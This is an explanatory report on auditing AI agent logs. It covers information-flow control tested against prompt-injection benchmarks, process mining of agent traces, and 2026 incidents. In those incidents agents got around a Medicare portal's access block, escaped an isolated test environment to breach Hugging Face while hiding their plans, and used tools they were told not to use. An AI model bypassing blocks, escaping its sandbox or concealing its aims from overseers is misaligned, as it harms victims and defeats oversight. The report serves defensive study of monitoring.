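Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a Microsoft system called FIDES that attaches two labels to all data. One records whether the source is trusted, and the other lists who may read the data. Anything derived from several inputs is untrusted if any input is, and only people who may read all the inputs may read the result. If a message draws on two pieces of data with permitted readers $S_1$ and $S_2$, the gate lets it go to the recipients $T$ only when

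$$T \subseteq S_1 \cap S_2$$

Suppose Anna and the staff may read her order history, but only the staff may read an internal note about suspected fraud. An email that draws on both may go only to staff, even if the agent paraphrases the note and a search for its exact words would miss the paraphrase.

Nobody can tell precisely which parts of its input a language model used. The simplest safe approach gives each response the labels of everything the model has read, so once the agent had read a fraud note, it could no longer write to Anna at all. FIDES therefore stores restricted data in a variable. The agent sees only the variable's name, which it can pass to a tool, and it can have an isolated model with no tools answer a narrow question about the contents.

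Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in the data agents read. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack. When they switched the policy checks off, attacks succeeded against all the designs they tested, including FIDES. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic agent using OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 16% more using o1.

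FIDES controls direct flows of data but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choices. If the agent asks the courier for proof of delivery only when an order has a fraud note, the request reveals the suspicion even if it contains only the order number. Costa and colleagues accept this gap. Closing it would essentially require banning calls with publicly visible effects after any call that might have read something secret.

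Their threat model also treats the user's messages as trusted, which suits an office assistant better than a shop whose users are its customers. If the shop labels those messages untrusted and forbids untrusted data from influencing payments, the agent can't grant any refund a customer requests. The shop could have an isolated model answer one yes-or-no question about the message, such as whether the customer reports the parcel missing, and let that answer influence the refund. A yes or no is too short to carry hostile instructions, but the customer could still lie about the parcel to get a refund.

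| What went wrong | Argument check | State check | Data-flow tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent pays a card that isn't on the order | Detects it | Detects it | Detects it only if the number came from a forbidden source |
| The agent identifies the wrong customer, and all later calls agree | Misses it | Detects it if the login is on record | Misses it if all the data came from trusted records |
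| An email paraphrases an internal note | Usually misses it | Misses it | Detects it |
| The customer lies about a missing parcel | Misses it | Detects it only with the courier's record | Misses it if the shop lets a yes or no through |

### The same trace can serve two purposes

Sometimes the data is also right, and the only open question is why the action took place. *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2011) discusses a hospital doctor who sends a patient's X-ray to his own private practice for a further test. Privacy rules allow this for treatment but not for profit.

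The auditor works out which sequences of actions would best serve treatment and compares them with the log. In the example, the X-ray alone is enough for a diagnosis 90% of the time. If it was enough and the doctor sent the record anyway, the auditor finds a violation, because no good treatment plan includes that step. If the X-ray was inconclusive, sending the record was right for the patient and also earned the doctor money, so the log would be the same whichever motive the doctor had.

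In general, let $B_{log}$ be the set of behaviours that could have produced the log and $B_p$ the set that best serves the purpose $p$. Then

$$B_{log} \cap B_p = \varnothing \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the actions were not solely for } p$$

If the two sets overlap, the log is compatible with the permitted purpose but doesn't prove that the person acted for that purpose. Tschantz and colleagues therefore call proof of compliance "practically impossible". They think this matters little when every behaviour that fits the log also serves the purpose, because the person then did what an honest person would have done.

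For the refund agent, the comparison can reveal needless steps. No sensible plan for Anna's refund would include opening five other customers' orders, for example. But the method assumes that the agent plans well, and Costa and colleagues note that language models make unnecessary tool calls by mistake, so a needless lookup is poor evidence of a hidden purpose, though still a good reason to read the trace.

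The reassurance about honest behaviour also depends on the facts in the model being true. If an agent believes a false report of a missing parcel, it does what an honest employee with the same information would do, but the shop still loses the money.

*Lawful and Accountable Personal Data Processing with GDPR-based Access and Usage Control* (2025) describes another approach, in which every request for personal data states its purpose and software checks it against the lawful purposes. If the agent fills in the purpose itself, the check tests only whether the stated purpose would be allowed. The shop would do better to take the purpose from the open refund request and permit lookups only for that request's customer.

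### When several agents share a refund

A shop might divide the workflow between a returns agent, which does I, L and E, and a payments agent, which does R and N, so the payments agent's trace never contains a check. If the shop applies the rule "no R unless E has come before it" to that trace alone, it blocks every refund. If it drops the rule for the payments agent, neither trace reveals a missing check.

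The shop has to join the traces, which means deciding which events belong together. Suppose Anna returns a jacket, a pair of shoes and a hat in one conversation. The returns agent checks the jacket and the shoes but not the hat, and the payments agent makes one payment for all three.

If each conversation counts as a case, the combined trace has two checks followed by a refund, so it satisfies the rule. Process miners use the term divergence for this mixing of unrelated steps in one case. If each item counts as a case, the trace reveals that a check is missing, but the single payment appears in three cases, so 150 euros is counted as 450. Process miners call this duplication convergence. *An Event Data Extraction Approach from SAP ERP for Process Mining* (2021) describes both problems for orders that contain several items.

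Object-centric event logs avoid the choice. Each event keeps a list of all the objects it concerns:

| Event | Agent | Step | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Returns | E | jacket |
| 2 | Returns | E | shoes |
| 3 | Payments | R | jacket, shoes, hat, payment 7 |

The rule can then require an earlier check for every item in the refund:

$$\forall e \in R\;\;\forall o \in \text{items}(e)\;\;\exists e' \in E:\;\; e' \prec e \,\wedge\, o \in \text{items}(e')$$

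The hat breaks the rule, and the payment still counts only once.

However, software that follows every link could merge the orders of unrelated customers. In an example from *An ER-Model-Based Framework for Case Notion Selection in Object-Centric Processes* (2026), one packaging event refers to two orders and so connects them. *Time and Relations into Focus* (2025) notes that the field has no widely accepted standard for this kind of data, and that existing formats don't make clear what an event did to its objects. The entry for event 3 lists the hat but doesn't show that the shop refunded it.

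An auditor can combine the agents' logs later, but a gate needs the combined record before the payment. *APPA* (2026) keeps one event log for all the agents working on a delegated task, and a tool can require that log to contain an earlier step. The payments agent's gate could therefore find a check that the returns agent made.

Checking each task separately can miss a total that nobody intended. Suppose agents may grant up to 20 euros of goodwill credit per conversation, and a customer with a recurring fault contacts the shop five times in a week. If the agents grant the full amount each time, all five traces conform, but the customer receives 100 euros, which the manager might never have approved. A gate can apply a limit per customer only if it uses a record shared across all tasks, like the one Kaptein and colleagues propose.

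### What it costs to record and review everything

More detailed records would close some of these gaps but would cost more. At Sysdig's ratio, a company whose agents make 100,000 calls a day would store about 700,000 process records a day, not counting file accesses and network connections. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that logging every model call, reasoning step and tool call would be impractically expensive for a bank.

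Different companies also hold different parts of the evidence. For one refund, the shop may have the tool calls, the model's provider the generated text, the payment service the transfer record, and the courier the proof of delivery. Srikumar and Nguyen propose a common format for agent traces with built-in privacy protection. That would make records easier to match, but the companies would still have to agree to share them.

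Srikumar and Nguyen recommend monitoring risky uses more heavily, and they cite network security, where companies may log only one data packet in 1,000. Sampling is better for estimating traffic statistics than for catching rare faults. If the shop kept one run in 1,000 and ten runs had skipped the check, the chance of keeping at least one of those ten would be about 1% (1 − 0.999¹⁰). Sampling single calls would be worse, because a stored refund's check would almost never be stored too. The shop should keep every E and R and save space on lookups.

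Checking in stages also reduces computing costs. Anthropic's classifiers for detecting policy violations in its models' output originally added 23% to these costs. According to Srikumar and Nguyen, running a light check on all traffic and a heavier analysis only on what it flags cut this to about 1%. Anything the light check misses never reaches the heavier analysis, so the light check has to be tuned to flag too much.

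People then have to judge what the software flags, which takes time and knowledge of the business. Overloaded reviewers may approve requests without looking, and Kaptein and colleagues point out that an approval covers the proposed action, not the steps that led to it. Even a careful reviewer can't see what the evidence leaves out. For the missing-parcel refund, the courier's delivery record would help more than a second reviewer would.

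## What have audits of agent logs found, and how late?

In small studies, audits of agent logs have mostly found skipped steps and agents doing work meant for other agents. In 2026, audits also found break-ins that nobody had ordered, including one at an Australian government website. OpenAI, whose agent was responsible, took up to 54 days to find that break-in and told the government 83 days after it happened.

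### Turning an agent's log into a process log

Developers already have tools that record every model call an agent makes, but these tools mainly show one run at a time for debugging. Process-mining software counts and compares events across runs, so it needs recurring events with standard names. Vu and colleagues at SAP therefore defined an event format for agents that follows XES, the standard for process-mining logs. Its events are a user's message, the start and finish of an agent's work, a call to the language model, a tool execution, and a handover to another agent. An event can also include its duration, its cost, any error message and, if the model supplies it, the model's reasoning.

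The simulated coffee shop's log showed added steps as well as the omissions described earlier. For example, a barista agent remade an item, which the specification did not provide for. The log also showed that the 371 cases used about 4.3 million tokens and cost $9.82, or less than three cents each. The customer-service agent used 604,000 tokens, and the other three agents used about a million each. These figures could help an auditor find an agent that keeps repeating permitted steps needlessly, which a check of step order alone might miss.

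Vu and colleagues then asked the 18 practitioners in the workshop what they thought of the results. Fourteen picked the differences between runs as one of the most valuable insights, and eight picked compliance. Fifteen reported at least a moderate gain in transparency. They gave these opinions after a guided tour of the dashboards, and 11 of the 18 were beginners with AI or had no experience of it. The survey is evidence that people would like to have such audits, but it does not show that the audits work, because Vu and colleagues did not measure whether participants could find violations correctly.

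### The same sum, 290 times

To study how runs of the same task differ, Fournier, Limonad and David (2025), in *Agentic AI Process Observability*, gave a team of three agents the calculation 1 + 2 − 3 × 4/5 290 times. One agent splits expressions into single operations, a calculator agent carries them out with arithmetic tools, and a manager agent delegates the work. In most runs, the manager used the tools itself, although it had been instructed not to.

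Fournier and colleagues found this because they treated each combination of agent and tool as a separate activity, so "the manager adds" and "the calculator adds" were different steps in the log. The fault would not have shown up in the answers, since an addition gives the same result whichever agent performs it, or in a list of tool names. In a company, the same kind of fault could let one agent both request and approve a payment, which the four-eyes rule forbids.

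The method also tries to separate intended differences between runs from accidental ones. Wherever the runs branch, a language model searches the agents' written instructions for a sentence that explains the branch. In one example, the calculator agent sometimes did the addition after the division, and sometimes the manager agent did. The model found an instruction that addition comes after division, but none about which agent should do it. This tells the developer that the order is deliberate and the change of agent is not.

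Fournier and colleagues first tried to fix the problem by giving the manager an empty list of tools, but it kept calling some tools. They then tightened the wording of the task and of the manager's role, and in the new runs only the calculator used the tools. The empty list apparently had not removed the manager's access. If so, the new wording only stopped the manager from using the tools. A developer who needs a guarantee that the manager won't use them would still have to remove its access.

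An audit that compares runs needs many of them, as does learning a model from past runs. To be 95% sure of seeing at least one run through a branch that agents take 1% of the time, the auditor needs 299 runs. Only 122 of the 290 runs had passed through the branch after the division, so Fournier and colleagues calculate that they would need 418 more runs to meet this standard at that branch. If the refund agent skipped the eligibility check once in 1,000 refunds, the shop would need about 3,000 traces to be 95% sure of having at least one example.

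### When most alarms turn out to be authorised work

Both of these studies used invented tasks. Snowflake, a company that sells data storage and analysis, tested a detector on agent sessions from inside the company. The detector reconstructs the order of requests, tool calls and results in a session and flags what looks dangerous. People then reviewed 610 flagged sessions:

| Reviewers' decision | Sessions | Share |
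|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 21 | 3.4% |
| Possible | 2 | 0.3% |
| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised work | 561 | 92.0% |

Even if every open case proved real, only about 8% of the alarms would be justified. The false alarms came mostly from security reviews, troubleshooting and permission checks, which involve the same operations as an attack. Neither the operation nor the detector's confidence distinguished false alarms from justified ones well, so the reviewers had to look at the original request, what the person had permission to do, and what had happened.

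The figures don't show how many dangerous sessions the detector missed, because the detector chose the sample. Snowflake built it to find people who misuse an agent, not agents that go beyond a legitimate request, although the confirmed cases included both. The company does not present the figures as the accuracy to expect in regular use. About 29 sessions were reviewed for each confirmed case, which suggests how much reading an audit of real work involves.

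### Incidents found late

In all the incidents below, agents acted outside the limits their developers had intended. The last column is inferred from accounts by the developers and the victims.

| Incident | When the agents acted | When someone noticed | How it came to light | What people could still undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents in an OpenAI test reach the open internet | By 26 May 2026 | About the same time | An internal OpenAI team spotted it | Nearly everything, since OpenAI could have stopped the tests |
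| An OpenAI agent enters Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | By 12 August | OpenAI reviewed records of past runs | The agency could close the weakness, but the agent had already read the files |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face by 16 July, OpenAI on 20 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in and OpenAI traced it to its agents | Hugging Face could replace its credentials, but not recall copied code |
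| Anthropic's models enter three organisations' systems | From April | Disclosed on 30 July | Anthropic announced it | The organisations could close the access, but not recall anything the models had read |
| OpenAI agents break into a German wiki | Spring | Some weeks before September | Reuters reported it | Unclear |

### The Medicare portal

In an internal test, OpenAI asked an agent to research public spending on medicine. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent tried to get information from a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The portal blocked some of the information, and the agent found a way around the block. It obtained aggregate statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and the Australian government called the impact minor.

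The dates come from emails and messages that a minister released to parliament in November, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges into a timeline. The break-in happened between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June in eastern Australia (18 June in California). OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, during a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, 29 days later, on 10 September.

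The email went to a public inbox for security tips, and nobody at the agency dealt with it for about a day and a half. The agency confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator did not hear of the incident until nine days after the email.

The longest part of the delay, up to 54 days, passed before OpenAI found the break-in in its own records. The next 29 days are harder to excuse. OpenAI attributed them to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. But OpenAI could have warned that the portal had a weakness without a full account of the agent's behaviour. While the weakness remained open, anyone else who found it could probably have used it too. OpenAI also had contacts in the Australian government. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory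 AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive about a week before the email.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the government's investigation would examine why the agency's own systems had not raised the alarm, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The answer isn't public. In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review but did not publish the review's findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

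In September, Marles described the agent's contacts with three other public bodies, including the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, as entirely normal. But according to the December timeline, the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from that institute before it turned to the Medicare portal. An auditor who looked only for successful break-ins would have missed this early attempt.

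### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. It had switched off some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. In its technical report, OpenAI describes how the agents got out of this environment and broke into its research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

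OpenAI staff had seen warning signs well before. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that by 26 May the models had reached the web and an internal team had noticed. In early July the agents overloaded a shared internal service they were using to exchange messages. The outage led to a security investigation, and OpenAI locked the service down. But according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*, the company did not yet grasp the full scale of what the agents were doing.

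The break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July, more than six weeks after the first sign. Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July and that OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

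The delay here had a different cause than in the Medicare case. OpenAI had the relevant records and people had looked at some of them, but nobody connected the evidence or stopped the tests. Once inside Hugging Face's systems, the agents did much of their work within 13 hours. An audit the next morning would have been too late to stop that work, but an investigation in late May might have prevented it.

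OpenAI also claims that the guardrails in its commercial products would have detected the incident as unsafe. That is plausible, because those guardrails review risky activity automatically and the test ran without them. But detection might not have prevented the incident, since OpenAI's team had already detected the agents' web access in May without stopping what followed.

### Anthropic's disclosure and the German wiki

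On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during wrongly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The earliest tests took place in April, three to four months before the disclosure. ITPro describes the disclosure as a response to the Hugging Face incident, which Hugging Face had announced two weeks earlier. Reuters reported a fourth Anthropic incident in September.

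Less is known about the break-in at the German wiki, which MLex's *OpenAI reworks framework to report AI-breakout cyberattacks* (2026) dates to the spring. According to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, OpenAI officials had known of it for weeks but said nothing publicly until Reuters reported it. The company then acknowledged that it and others needed to be more open about such incidents.

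In several of these cases, the developer knew long before the public or the victim did. Faster audits would shorten only the time it takes the developer to find out.

### Would a declared workflow have named the step as a deviation?

The public accounts mention no declared workflow for any of these runs, so the answers here are inference.

A check against a declared workflow would probably have caught the Medicare portal case if the workflow had contained a rule such as "when a site refuses access, do not try to get the same data another way". The refusal was the result of a call, so it would be in the trace. A workflow with a single step called "search the web" would have permitted everything the agent did. The rule is harder to write than it looks, because software would have to distinguish a refusal from a time-out, and an attempt to get around the refusal from an ordinary retry.

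The Hugging Face case is less straightforward because OpenAI had told the agents to attack, so a rule against attacks would have blocked the test itself. The steps were unwanted because of their target, so the natural rule is "no connection to anything outside the test environment". Under that rule, the agents' steps would have counted as a deviation by 26 May at the latest. OpenAI had intended this restriction and tried to enforce it by isolating the environment, but the agents found a route that OpenAI had not foreseen. A checker that read only the agents' tool calls might also have missed that route, since one call can hide many operations.

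The messages between the agents would have been even harder to catch, because writing a file to a shared service can be a normal step for any one agent. The pattern appears only when someone compares the agents' traces. A rule would have had to forbid writing files to the service or cover all the agents together.

A check against a declared workflow seems least likely to have caught the problem in Anthropic's tests. If whoever configured the tests had also written the list of permitted targets, the same mistake could have put real organisations on it, and the traces would have conformed to the workflow. Too little is public about the wiki case to say whether a check would have caught it.

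### What an audit can judge that a check on each step cannot

Some evidence about a step appears only later. Suppose the refund agent refunds a jacket exactly as the workflow requires, and three days later the warehouse opens the return parcel and finds it empty. No check at the time of the refund could have used that fact. An auditor can match refunds with opened parcels and may find that most of the empty ones came from a few addresses.

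An agent's purpose also tends to be clear only from the whole record. OpenAI concluded that its agents broke into Hugging Face as a by-product of trying to solve their assigned tests. No single call in the traces could support that conclusion. Snowflake's reviewers likewise needed the whole session to tell whether the person or the agent had set the goal.

Vu and colleagues point out that without recorded reasoning, analysts can find that an agent deviated but not why. But this reasoning is the agent's own account and can mislead the auditor. The nonprofit METR sent researchers to OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face incident. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 notes and messages, so the researchers used AI models to help analyse them. METR's chief scientist called that analysis "very credulous" because the agents' reasoning often swayed it, according to The Indian Express'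 *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. An auditor should therefore treat a stated reason as a claim and compare it with what the agent did. If the refund agent's reasoning includes "eligibility confirmed" but the trace contains no E, the trace is the better evidence.

An audit can also help decide who is responsible. If the refund agent skipped the check, the cause might be the model, a vague instruction, a faulty tool or a manager who told it to go ahead. The trace and surrounding records can often show which it was, but who should answer for the result is a matter of law. In the Medicare case, the Australian Federal Police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The rapid review asked the government to consider a new offence for companies that develop a model that does harm and fail to take reasonable steps to prevent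 it. Under such a law, records of what a company knew and when could become important evidence.

Finally, audits provide material for better rules. Snowflake plans to turn its well-supported findings into fixed test cases for checking later versions of its detector. A shop could do the same with every confirmed fault in a refund. Sometimes the right correction is to add a permitted step instead of a ban. As part of its explanation, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses difficult tasks that gave the agents no safe exit. A workflow for such tasks could include "report that the task cannot be done" as an acceptable ending. A determined agent could still look for another way to complete the task, but an agent has more reason to do so if it has no permitted way to give up.

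### Records that are complete and hard to alter

These audits depend on keeping the records. OpenAI could find the Medicare break-in in August only because it still had the traces from June. If it had deleted them after 30 days, the review would have found nothing, and Australia might never have heard of the incident.

Audits should also distinguish missing data from good behaviour. Snowflake's system treats a lost input, an empty response or an unreadable answer from the model as a failure that someone must deal with. Otherwise, a crashed detector would produce the same result as a day without incidents.

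The agent must not be able to change its own log. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents tried to keep their plans secret and gained access to a cluster of OpenAI's computers. In a similar incident, agents might alter or delete a log stored on a machine they can reach.

A common way to make changes visible is a hash chain. A hash function turns any piece of data into a short code, and even a tiny change to the data gives a different code. Each entry $e_i$ in the log gets a code that also depends on the previous one:

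$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, e_i)$$

Suppose the refund agent did I, L, R, N, and an employee later inserts an E before the R to hide the mistake. That changes the code at that position and every code after it. If the shop's auditor received the last code on the evening of the refund, she can recalculate the chain and see that the last code no longer matches hers. She has to keep her copy where the employee can't reach it, or he could recalculate the whole chain and replace her copy too.

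The chain proves only that nobody has altered the entries since she received the code. It can't show that the log was complete to begin with. A refund made outside the recorded tools would leave the chain intact, so the comparison with the bank statement is still necessary.

The reviewers' decisions need similar protection. Snowflake requires a written reason for each decision and lets reviewers add to the record but not change it. If a reviewer marks a session as authorised and it later turns out to be an attack, others can still see the original decision and the reason for it.

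Outside auditors also need enough access. OpenAI limited METR's investigation to the week of the attack and let the researchers into its offices for only a few days, according to The Indian Express. METR's 91-page report was the fullest account of that week. OpenAI's own report covered the two months of warning signs, but in less depth. The explanation for why nobody acted in May therefore comes mainly from the company itself.

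### What the law requires companies to record

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires AI systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness or select job applicants, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. Articles 19 and 26 require the systems' providers and the organisations that use them to keep any logs they control for at least six months. That is longer than the 54 days OpenAI needed in the Medicare case.

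These duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now begin on 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as credit and employment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts.

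The Act also has gaps. Vu and colleagues complain that such frameworks often state principles without giving businesses a way to carry them out. Article 12 states the logs' purpose but prescribes no event format, so two companies could both comply with logs that an auditor could not easily compare. None of the three articles requires a hash chain or similar protection against later changes. An agent that only handles refunds would probably not count as high-risk. The Act also largely exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market, so its logging duties might not have covered the internal tests behind the 2026 incidents, even if those duties had been in force.

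Keeping a log doesn't oblige a company to tell anyone what is in it, a problem Australia is starting to address. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports that companies will have to report immediately when their models go rogue. But the recommendation the government accepted is only to "consider" compulsory reporting within a set time. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027. Another recommendation is to explore legal protection for developers who promptly report incidents and near misses. That could matter as much as the deadline, because a company that expects to be penalized for what it finds in its logs has a reason to search them slowly.
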